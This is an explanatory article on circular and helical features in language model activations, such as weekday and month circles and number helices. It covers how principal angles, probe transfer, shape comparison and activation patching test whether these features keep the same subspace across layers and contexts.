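# Circular and Helical Features for Numbers and Calendar Concepts: Do Language Models Keep Them in the Same Subspace Across Layers and Contexts?

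## What are circular and helical features in a language model?

Circular and helical features are geometric patterns in a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes to predict what comes next in a text. In a circular feature, the activations for the values of a repeating concept lie in order around a circle. The days of the week are the standard example, with Sunday next to Monday, and the months are another. In a helical feature, the activations go around a circle while also advancing along a line. This shape suits whole numbers, which keep increasing while their last digit repeats every ten numbers.

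*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported the circles in GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, and in Mistral 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reported the helix in three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes another shape, a sphere on which the activations for stars and constellations lie at the positions those objects have in the night sky.

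A model computes new activations at each layer and for each text. Finding a circle at one layer, in one kind of sentence, therefore doesn't show that the same circle exists at other layers or in other kinds of sentences, or that it lies in the same subspace if it does.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length: 4,096 of them in Mistral 7B. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in Mistral's case. The models in question are all transformers, a design in which each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of artificial neurons, works on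 one token's vector at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds something to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l) is the vector for one token as it enters layer l. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and liken it to a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and every layer communicates through it. Each token position has its own vector, so a weekday circle found at the word "Monday" describes the vector at that position, and the vector at the end of the same sentence may look quite different.

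Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, information stays there until a later layer cancels it, and it can persist through many layers without any of them maintaining it. Elhage and colleagues also note that the residual stream has no preferred set of axes. Rotating the whole space, and every layer's weights to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the 512th number in the vector has no special meaning of its own. But the rotation has to be the same at every layer because all the layers add to one sum, so it makes sense to take a circle's plane from layer 8 and look for it at layer 20.

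### Directions, subspaces and the tools for finding them

A direction is a vector of length one, and the reading of an activation x along a direction v is the dot product v·x, a single number. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few chosen directions, so two directions give a plane. Mistral's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a plane is a very small part of it, and most of the work is finding the right one. Three tools recur in the literature.

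Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. It needs no labels, but its ranking of directions depends on the chosen texts as well as the model, and the largest variation isn't necessarily the interesting one. In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues usually saw the circles best in the second and third components. The first component measured a sort of intensity, which appeared as the circle's radius, so they thought the whole structure was perhaps best described as a cone.

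A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that a researcher fits to read some quantity from activations. To fit a linear probe, the researcher takes many activations x, each with its correct answer y, and finds the matrix W and offset b that bring Wx + b closest to y. A circular probe is a linear probe whose target is a point on a unit circle instead of a single number. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the information in linear form, but the model may not use it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate claims about the formation of a representation from claims about its use, and criticize the literature for often conflating them.

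The third tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), starts without a named concept. It is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training minimises

‖x − D·ReLU(E·x)‖² + λ · (number of dictionary elements in use)

where E computes how strongly each element is active, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the columns of D are the directions themselves. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second a long list of ingredients (in practice a smoother stand-in replaces the count). Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. For Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 elements.

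A circle is hard to represent with such a dictionary because it has no preferred set of directions. Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial points spread evenly around a circle. With ten elements, the learned directions spread out around the circle, and only some were active for any one point. The elements still end up close together, so the team could recover whole circles, including the weekday circle, by grouping elements with similar directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the underlying mismatch, which is that recent versions of the theory allow multi-dimensional features while each dictionary element is still one-dimensional.

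### The linear representation hypothesis, and why a circle is a counterexample

That mismatch goes back to an assumption behind much of the field, the linear representation hypothesis. In its one-dimensional form it holds that a model represents each feature of a text by one direction, and that an activation is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

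One term might stand for "mentions cats", another for "is in French". A model can represent far more features than it has dimensions because only a few are active at once. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) formalizes this as f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of A are the directions and z(x) is a list of non-negative strengths, nearly all zero.

Now take the weekdays. Number them from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and put day k at the point

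(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

If the seven days are spaced evenly around a unit circle, about 51 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Both are one day from Monday, and the circle puts them at equal distances from it. On a number line from 0 to 6, Sunday would be six times as far from Monday as Tuesday is. Real activations come fairly close to even spacing. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between consecutive days in Llama-3.1-8B.

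Placing every day next to both of its neighbours takes two coordinates read together, because the week is a cycle and a single direction has two ends. On the horizontal axis, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, 0.62. Tilting the direction ten degrees towards Tuesday gives all seven days different values, but their order from highest to lowest is Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, which puts Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

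A circular feature is still linear in some senses. The circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so a linear probe can read both of its coordinates. Responding to the weekday result in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah distinguished two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a longer vector. Olah thought the second claim was much deeper, and a circular feature can satisfy it. The circle does contradict the claim that all features are single directions, which Lee and colleagues call the strong form of the hypothesis. No number of circular features would contradict the weak form, that some features are single directions, and Lee and colleagues criticize it for being so hard to refute.

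One can defend even the one-dimensional form by supposing that the model has seven separate features, one for each day, whose directions happen to be arranged in a ring. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) makes a similar argument for the months, whose circular arrangement matches the pattern in which month-related features are active together. Olah suggested testing for continuity. If a model puts "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some reason to regard the circle as one feature rather than a collection. In the most direct test so far, Gupta and colleagues found that the activations behave more like seven discrete states than a continuous ring, which favours the collection, at least for weekdays. Layers can be compared without settling this dispute, because seven points on a heptagon span a plane just as a full ring does.

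### When a feature really needs two dimensions

Any two features can be plotted against each other in two dimensions, even if they are unrelated. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a criterion for when a feature is itself multi-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, that are either separable or a mixture. Otherwise, it is irreducible.

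A feature is separable if its two parts are statistically independent, meaning p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places. The two occur together all the time, but on their account knowing one does not help predict the other, so there is no reason to treat the pair as a single feature. A feature is a mixture if its parts do not occur together, so that for some share of the inputs one part is constant while only the other varies. Their example is the breed of a dog when each breed has its own axis. A poodle has a value of zero on the axes for beagle, terrier and every other breed.

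Real data seldom meet either condition exactly. Even latitude and longitude are not perfectly independent, because of how land is distributed on Earth. The definition therefore comes with two measures of how closely the data meet the conditions.

The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. A value near zero means that some rotation makes the parts almost independent. For seven equally common days on a perfect heptagon, the minimum is about 1.95 of the 2.81 bits needed to name a day, so under any rotation, knowing one coordinate leaves very few possible values for the other.

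The ε-mixture index looks for a narrow band, at any angle and offset, that catches as many of the points as possible:

M(f) = max over v, c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so the band extends on either side of its centre line by a tenth of the points' typical distance from that line. A high index suggests a mixture. On the ideal heptagon, no such band contains more than two of the seven days, so the index is 2/7, or 29 percent. If the model had given each day its own axis, as in the dog example, six of the seven days would be at exactly zero on any one axis, and the index would be 6/7, or 86 percent.

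An irreducible feature should thus have a high separability index and a low mixture index. When Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of SAE elements from GPT-2 on the two measures combined, the weekday group came 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. These rankings are good evidence for the measures, though several groups without an obvious interpretation scored higher. A more basic limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the definition depends only on how the activations are distributed, so a feature could pass both tests without affecting the model's output.

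### From a circle to a helix

A helix has the shape of a spiral staircase. Seen from above it is a circle, and seen from the side it climbs. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), which lists it among several candidate shapes for numbers, describes it as a "circle that advances along a line". For a whole number a and a period of 10, the simplest version is

(a, cos 2πa/10, sin 2πa/10)

The numbers 3 and 13 have the same angle because they have the same last digit, but 13 is ten units further along the axis. The numbers 9 and 10 are neighbours in both angle and position along the axis, although their last digits, 9 and 0, are as far apart as digits can be. The helix combines an ordinary number line, given by the first coordinate, with a circle of last digits, given by the other two.

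A matrix C, estimated from data, maps the three coordinates into the residual stream, where the helix occupies a three-dimensional subspace that is not aligned with the stream's own axes. The generalized helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted has one linear coordinate and several periods, each with its own sine and cosine pair (a Fourier feature). Some parts of this structure can change while others stay the same, so two layers might have the same number line but different circles for the last digit.

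### Same shape, same subspace, same role

Suppose the activations for the seven days form a circle at layer 5 of a model and again at layer 20. This suggests that they have the same shape at both layers, up to some change of coordinates. Whether two shapes count as the same depends on which changes we allow. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that rotations and uniform rescaling preserve angles, while a general invertible linear map preserves the dimension of a subspace and little else about its geometry. If we allow any invertible linear map, a circle and a long thin ellipse have the same shape.

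Two circles of the same shape can lie in different subspaces. Engels and colleagues tested their method on an artificial dataset of points in ten dimensions, half on a circle in the plane of the first two axes and half on an identical circle in the plane of the third and fourth. The two planes have no direction in common. Layers 5 and 20 could differ in this way if some layer in between wrote the day into a new plane and erased it from the old one.

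Even if the planes at two layers coincide, the days may be rotated within them. For example, if Monday at layer 20 sits where Wednesday sat at layer 5, and the other days are rotated by the same angle, a circular probe trained on layer 5 will be off by two days for every day at layer 20, even though the subspace is the same.

A shared subspace also doesn't establish a shared causal role, meaning that the model's later computation uses the plane at both layers and for the same purpose. The residual stream keeps whatever no layer removes, so the day could still be readable at layer 20, long after the last layer that uses it. Evidence about causal role has to come from interventions such as activation patching, in which a researcher replaces part of an activation in one run with a value from another and sees how the output changes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in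 Neural Networks*, grade claims about features on six levels, from presence in the activations to an explanation of the computation. They put a successful probe near the bottom and require an intervention for anything near the top. A feature's presence can suggest the wrong computation. Llama-3.1-8B has a circle for the months, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that it works out six months after August by ordinary base-10 addition, first reaching 14 and then converting that to February.

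## How can one tell whether two layers or contexts use the same subspace?

Researchers have four main ways to test whether two layers use the same subspace. They can measure the angles between the two subspaces, apply a probe trained on one layer to the activations of another, compare the shapes that the activations form, or patch part of an activation and see how the model's output changes. These methods can give different answers about the same pair of layers because each misses something that another detects. All four can also be used to compare contexts, such as two texts or two tasks.

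### Principal angles

Two planes in three-dimensional space always share a direction, so one angle describes how far apart they are. In 4,096 dimensions, two planes may share no direction, so two angles are needed, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair. Two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles.

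To compute them, a researcher takes perpendicular unit vectors that span the first subspace and makes them the columns of a matrix A, then does the same for the second subspace with a matrix B. Any unit vector in the first subspace has the form Aa, where a is a short list of coordinates, and any unit vector in the second has the form Bb. The cosine of the angle between them is

(Aa)·(Bb) = aᵀ(AᵀB)b

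The largest value this expression can reach is the largest singular value of AᵀB, which any linear algebra package will compute. Repeating the search among the remaining perpendicular directions gives the other singular values, so the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), which uses the angles to compare what different robots can sense, credits this result to Björck and Golub and illustrates it with two planes:

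span(e₁, e₂) and span(e₁, cos 60° e₂ + sin 60° e₃)

Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ are perpendicular axes. The planes share e₁, and their second axes are 60 degrees apart. AᵀB has 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the angles are 0 and 60 degrees.

Now suppose that a weekday circle lies in the second plane, with Monday along e₁ and Tuesday 51.4 degrees further round. Tuesday's coordinates along the three axes are 0.62, 0.39 and 0.68. A circular probe for the first plane picks up only the first two, and puts Tuesday at about 32 degrees. That is still closer to Tuesday's correct position than to Monday's, so rounding to the nearest day gives the right answer, as it does for the other six days. The same tilt causes errors for months, which are only 30 degrees apart. With January along e₁, March should be at 60 degrees, but the probe puts it at 41, which is closer to February.

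Papers reduce the angles to one number in different ways. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* uses the smallest angle, which is zero for these two planes. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) uses the mean squared cosine, here (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, and found on this measure that Llama 3 8B represents different kinds of meaning in largely separate subspaces, with some overlap between spatial and ordinal relations. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, take the square root of the sum of the squared angles, which gives 1.05 radians. For circles, the largest angle matters most. If the second angle were 90 degrees, the smallest angle would still be zero, but the first plane's probe would receive only the horizontal coordinate, which is the same for Tuesday and Sunday.

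### How much overlap to expect

Two unrelated subspaces in a large space are nearly perpendicular. A random unit vector in d dimensions has an average squared component of 1/d along any axis, so its average squared projection onto a k-dimensional subspace is k/d. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) proves that k/d is also the expected mean squared cosine between two random k-dimensional subspaces. For planes in 4,096 dimensions, this is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. The root mean square cosine is 0.022, which corresponds to an angle of 88.7 degrees. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) got the same figure in a simulation by averaging the angles between random low-rank subspaces in a residual stream of about 4,000 dimensions.

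The chance level is different for the smallest angle, because larger subspaces contain more directions that could form a close pair. Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of the same space have a smallest angle of only about 72 degrees. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* therefore draws 1,000 random pairs of subspaces with the same dimensions as those it compares, and uses the fifth percentile of their smallest angles as the threshold that an observed angle must fall below.

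Above-chance overlap is weak evidence that two layers of the same model use the same subspace, because the residual stream preserves some of the earlier representation by default. Suppose the layers between 5 and 20 add a second weekday circle, with three times the radius, in a plane perpendicular to the first. The days at layer 20 then lie on a single circle that combines the two, and its plane makes angles of about 72 degrees with the old one. Only a tenth of the squared distance between any two days lies inside the old plane. But the mean squared cosine is 0.1, about 200 times the chance level, and a probe trained at layer 5 would still work perfectly because the coordinates it uses haven't changed. A researcher who reported only the comparison with chance, or only the probe's accuracy, would miss that most of the circle now lies outside the old plane.

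The token "Monday" enters the first layer as the same vector in every sentence (apart from a position signal in models such as GPT-2), so its weekday plane in early layers can hardly depend on the sentence. Agreement between texts is therefore expected there. It is more informative in later layers, after attention has mixed in the surrounding words, or at a token position where no day is mentioned.

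*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) compares the subspaces of features in general across the 26 layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Most SAE latents, or dictionary elements, are active on few tokens. The paper calls those active on more than a tenth of tokens dense. Sun and colleagues took the latents active on more than a fifth of tokens at each layer, computed the principal angles between the subspaces they span at every pair of layers, and recorded the median. The median angles were low among layers 0 to 4 and among layers 10 to 22, but large between the last few layers and all earlier ones. For 100 randomly chosen ordinary latents per layer, the median was near 90 degrees for every pair of layers.

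The random control doesn't show whether ordinary features move to a new subspace at each layer, because Sun and colleagues drew a fresh sample at each layer from dictionaries of about 16,000 elements. Even if every feature kept its direction from the first layer to the last, two samples of 100 would have fewer than one feature in common on average, and the angles would still be near 90 degrees. The control does show that the pattern for dense elements isn't an artefact. That pattern shows that a subspace can stay in place for a dozen layers, but the dense elements that the team could interpret track things like the position in a sentence or the part of speech, which matter for almost every token. A weekday feature is active on very few tokens, so one has to follow that feature itself to learn whether it stays in place.

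### Probe transfer

The most direct way to follow a feature across layers is to fit a circular probe at one layer, apply it unchanged at another, and check whether it still puts each day in the right place on the circle.

Unlike principal angles, this test can detect a rotation of the days within an unchanged plane. If each day moves one place around the circle, and the first axis of each basis points at Monday, AᵀB is a rotation matrix for 51.4 degrees. Its singular values are both 1, so both principal angles are zero, even though the old probe now classifies every Monday as Tuesday.

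A failed transfer is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the circle may have moved to another plane, rotated within the old one, or only shifted its centre. A shift of one and a half radii in Monday's direction is enough to make the probe wrong about every day but Monday, even if the plane and orientation stay the same. To separate these cases, the researcher can project the new activations onto the old plane, subtract their mean, and fit a new two-dimensional probe to the result. If that probe succeeds, the old plane still contains the days, and if it fails, they are represented elsewhere. Whether a paper re-centres or rescales the activations before applying the old probe also matters, because each adjustment corrects for one kind of change.

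A probe can also transfer successfully when the two subspaces differ. In the example of the tilted planes, the old probe named all seven days correctly even though one of the principal angles was 60 degrees. The average error in degrees would have revealed the tilt. Like any successful probe, a successful transfer doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe decodes.

Probes can be transferred between tasks in the same way as between layers. For instance, Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for several periods to the sums in ordinary addition problems, then applied them to questions about months, weekdays and hours.

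### Comparing shapes

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), as Jiang and colleagues describe it, compares systems through the relations between pairs of examples. For the weekdays, a researcher lists the distances between all 21 pairs of days at layer 5, does the same at layer 20, and correlates the two lists. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.87 apart, days with one day between them are 1.56 apart, and days with two between them are 1.95 apart. These distances are the same wherever the circle lies in the residual stream, so RSA cannot show whether the two layers use the same subspace. The table shows the results the three methods would give for a perfectly even weekday circle at both layers.

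| The circle at the second layer | Principal angles | Old probe, rounded to the nearest day | RSA correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane, same orientation | 0°, 0° | All days right | 1 |
| Same plane, rotated by one day | 0°, 0° | Every day off by one | 1 |
| Plane tilted by 60° around a shared axis | 0°, 60° | All days right | 1 |
| Plane perpendicular to the old one in every direction | 90°, 90° | No usable reading | 1 |

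Trained models can represent different variables with identical shapes in perpendicular subspaces. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences generated jointly by five hidden processes, three of them of the same type. The models saw only the combined tokens. Tracking all the joint states would have required 242 dimensions, whereas tracking each process separately requires ten in total. During training the activations settled into about ten dimensions, with each process in its own subspace at right angles to the others. An RSA comparison of two processes of the same type could therefore find a close match in shape even though their subspaces share no directions. The three processes were different variables at the same layer, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would store one variable in several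 places.

RSA is still useful alongside principal angles, since the two can change independently. Jiang and colleagues measured both how far the main subspace rotates from layer to layer and what share of its nearest neighbours each example keeps, in 31 models, on the grounds that neither determines the other. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* also uses principal angles together with centred kernel alignment, another measure of similarity in shape. In that paper's simulations, the chance level for centred kernel alignment was up to 0.2, because even a random projection preserves some of the structure in the data. A value well above 0.2 together with angles near 88.7 degrees would mean a similar structure in an unrelated subspace.

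### Patching a subspace

Unlike the methods described so far, activation patching changes the model's computation. It copies part of an activation from a run on a counterfactual prompt into a run on the original prompt. If the copied part encodes the day of the week and later layers use it, the answer should change to fit the counterfactual day.

The hard part is choosing what to copy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. Suppose we run it on (0, 1) and want it to behave as if the first input were 1. Copying the first neuron's value from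 a run on (1, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false", because the rotation has mixed both inputs into each neuron. If we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and then rotate back, the sum becomes 1.88 and the network answers "true".

Nobody knows the right rotation for a language model in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it by gradient descent. The researcher first states a hypothesis as a small causal model, for instance that the answer depends on a starting month and a number of months to add. In the version that Feucht and colleagues use, DAS then learns a matrix R with k perpendicular unit columns and replaces the original activation h_o with

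h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

where h_c is the activation from the counterfactual prompt. Rᵀh_c and Rᵀh_o are the k coordinates of the two activations inside the subspace. The formula takes their difference, converts it back into a full-length vector and adds it to h_o. If the subspace were a weekday plane, with Monday at (1, 0) in the original and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) in the counterfactual, the patch would add (−0.38, 0.78) within the plane and change nothing in the other 4,094 dimensions. Training adjusts R until the patched model's answers match those of the causal model, and leaves the language model's own weights alone. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the expected answer. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the procedure, it is measured on data that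 played no part in the training.

One way to compare layers with DAS is to learn a separate R at each layer and compute the principal angles between the resulting subspaces. A stricter test, similar to probe transfer, is to learn R at one layer and use it to patch at another. Both methods are less informative if the subspace is too large. If k equalled the full width of the residual stream, the patch would replace the entire activation and could succeed without locating anything. Feucht and colleagues tried sizes up to 8 for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition, and the largest usually worked best. Even an eight-dimensional subspace can hold several other features besides the calendar circle.

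Patching can also succeed at two layers when the model uses the subspace only once. A patch at layer 5 stays in the residual stream, so it may work only because some component at layer 18 reads the altered value, and a patch at layer 17 would work for the same reason. The layer at which patching stops working helps to locate where the model uses the subspace. Feucht and colleagues used this method to tie the addition step in Llama-3.1-8B's calendar arithmetic to a single layer.

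A perfect score can also leave it unclear what a subspace encodes. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a subspace that scored 100 percent when tested as a variable for the relation between the two words, but closer inspection showed that it encoded each word's identity and not the relation. In a second network, trained to judge whether two pairs of items had the same relation (equal or unequal), the subspace also scored 100 percent, but it did encode the relations and could not be broken down into the items. Similarly, a subspace that seems to encode the resulting month might instead encode the starting month and the number of months to add.

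### Why the same circle can appear almost anywhere

Before applying any of these methods, a researcher usually sees plots in which the months form a circle at both layers. These plots are weak evidence that the layers share a representation, because the statistics of ordinary text are enough to produce the circle.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it for word embedding models such as word2vec, which are much simpler than transformers and give each word one fixed vector according to the words that appear near it. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i and P(i, j) the frequency with which words i and j appear close together. Define

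M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

M(i, j) is positive if the two words appear together more often than chance would predict, and negative if they appear together less often. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that training makes the dot product of two word vectors approximate M(i, j).

Now number the months from 0 to 11. In English Wikipedia, M for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them: January and February have about the same value as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. It means that M(m, j) = C(j − m) for some function C that is the same forwards and backwards. Multiply this matrix by a list of cosines, one for each month, and the result is

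Σⱼ C(j − m) cos(2πj/12) = λ₁ cos(2πm/12)

with λ₁ = Σ C(s) cos(2πs/12), summed over the twelve possible intervals s. To see why, write j as m + s and expand the cosine. The terms with a sine cancel, because each interval forwards has a partner backwards. So the multiplication returns the same list of cosines, scaled by λ₁. In other words, the cosines are an eigenvector of M. The sines are another, with the same λ₁, and so are the cosines and sines that go round two or more times a year, each pair with a λ of its own. Since the dot products of the word vectors have to reproduce M, the vector for month m, in its principal components, is proportional to

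(√λ₁ cos(2πm/12), √λ₁ sin(2πm/12), √λ₂ cos(4πm/12), √λ₂ sin(4πm/12), …)

In the Wikipedia data, C decays roughly exponentially as the interval grows, which makes λ₁ the largest. The first two principal components therefore show the months evenly spaced around a circle.

The theory closely matches the data. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the analysis on a Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. The interval alone accounted for 87 percent of the variation in M between pairs of months. In the resulting embeddings, the median step from one month to the next was 31 degrees in the first plane and 66 degrees in the second, compared with predictions of 30 and 60.

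The second plane matters for the choice of subspace because its coordinates bend the circle up and down like the rim of a saddle. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found such a bend in the month and weekday loops at layer 8 of Mistral 7B. The bend is not visible in the two-dimensional plots of Engels and colleagues. Comparing only the circle's main plane between two layers thus leaves out part of the structure, which could stay in place while the plane moves, or the reverse.

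The derivation determines the dot products between the month vectors, which don't change if all the vectors are rotated together. It therefore predicts the shape but not which subspace the shape lies in. The same is true of the theory that Modell and colleagues propose. They assume that nearby values of a concept, such as dates in a year, have similar directions in activation space, and prove that distances along the resulting curve are then proportional to distances in the concept. Rotating the whole curve leaves those distances unchanged. Both theories would therefore lead one to expect a circle at layer 5 and another at layer 20, whether or not the two circles share any direction.

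The circle is also hard to remove. Karkada and colleagues set M to zero for every pair of months, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts, and built 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the altered matrix. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because other words also carry information about the season. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" didn't restore the order.

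The proofs concern word embeddings, so how far this carries over to language models has to be tested. Karkada and colleagues also found the predicted geometry in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, along with an effect of context that the theory doesn't cover. When the prompt is only the word "May", which is also a common verb, its activation lies off the circle at every layer. When "The month of the year is" comes before it, the distortion fades over successive layers. The context changed the shape itself, which cannot happen if each word has a fixed vector.

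*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* also found a circle, by training a small autoencoder to compress lists of the words that occur in Wikipedia passages. The months formed a circle both in a PCA of the raw data and in the autoencoder's learned weights. The circle appeared in the weights because the autoencoder had too few dimensions to give each word its own, so it placed words that occur together in similar directions. When it had more dimensions, the circle disappeared and the months' directions became perpendicular to each other.

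The same paper trained a second network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using data in which every pair of numbers occurred together equally often. A circle still formed, not from correlations but because the network needed sines and cosines to do the sums. The network was 94 percent accurate when the researchers kept only the subspace with those sines and cosines, and 3 percent accurate when they removed only that subspace. On a plot, this circle looks much like the one that the months form because of their correlations.

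## Does a weekday circle found at one layer work at neighbouring layers?

In Mistral 7B, a weekday circle found at one layer can work at a neighbouring layer, depending on how the researcher finds the circle's plane. Engels and colleagues found two planes at layer 8, one by grouping the elements of a sparse autoencoder and one by fitting a circular probe to calendar questions. Changing the day in either plane at layer 8 changed the model's answers. At layer 6, the same change still changed the answers when made in the autoencoder plane, but had no effect in the probe plane. They tested these changes only at layers 6 to 10.

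### How the team found the circles

For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues used SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained and released. They sorted the roughly 25,000 dictionary elements for layer 7 into 1,000 clusters of elements with similar directions, and inspected about half by eye. For Mistral, they trained their own SAEs for layers 8, 16 and 24 of 32, on more than a billion tokens of general text and instructions.

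Mistral's dictionaries, with 65,536 elements, were too large for the same clustering algorithm, so the team used a simpler one on the layer 8 dictionary. This algorithm links each element to the two others closest to it in direction, cuts every link with a cosine below 0.5, and treats each group that remains connected as a cluster. It can gather a whole circle even though elements on opposite sides point in opposite directions. If seven elements, one for each day, were spaced evenly around a flat circle, Monday's and Tuesday's would have a cosine of 0.62, above the cut-off. Monday's and Wednesday's would have a cosine of −0.22, too low for a direct link, but both would be linked to Tuesday's.

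The weekday cluster appeared over a fairly wide range of cut-off values. Below that range, the weekday elements merged into one huge cluster with most of the dictionary, and above it they broke apart. The number of links per element made little difference.

To see what a cluster represents, they ran the SAE on many activations and rebuilt each one using only that cluster's elements, skipping tokens where none of those elements was active. They then plotted the rebuilt activations along pairs of principal components. The GPT-2 plots showed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. The Mistral plots showed circles for the days and the months, with "weekend" tokens between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" tokens between December and January. The team looked at about 2,000 of Mistral's 2,700 clusters and found no other clear example.

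Leaving out the inactive tokens, so that only weekday tokens remain, makes a circle much easier to see. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of reading notes, points out that the main differences among the remaining tokens will then separate the days. The circle is therefore a property of the weekday part of the activation and needn't be prominent in the activation as a whole.

The GPT-2 weekday cluster was less regular than a perfect heptagon. Its separability index was 0.95 bits and its mixture index 48 percent, compared with 1.95 bits and 29 percent for seven evenly spaced points. It still stood out, since *Notes on Geometry Papers* reports that most GPT-2 clusters scored below 0.2 bits on separability. The month result was less secure, because the cluster fell from 28th to 105th when the team ordered clusters by their worse rank on the two measures instead of by the product of the two scores.

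These results do not compare layers within a model. The GPT-2 circles come from layer 7 and the Mistral circles from layer 8, and the team had no clustering results for Mistral's other two dictionaries.

### Calendar sums

Testing whether models use the circles requires a task that depends on them. The weekday task used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", with every starting day and every number of days from one to seven, for a total of 49 prompts. The month version had 144 prompts, covering 12 starting months and additions of one to twelve months. An answer counted as correct if the right day or month had the highest score among the possible ones.

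| Model | Weekday sums correct, of 49 | Month sums correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Although GPT-2 has both circles, it does about as well as random guessing, which would get 7 weekday sums and 12 month sums right. A model can evidently have a circle without being able to calculate with it. Llama and Mistral had trouble with notation instead, doing little better than chance when the same problems were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

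Thirteen of Mistral's 18 wrong weekday answers were one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong month answers were one month too early. It failed every question about seven days from now. Llama's weekday errors look more like default answers, since 18 of the 20 were "Tuesday" or "Thursday". The interventions used all the prompts, including those the model had answered wrongly, so even a perfect method of changing the day would sometimes produce a wrong answer.

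### Moving an activation to another day

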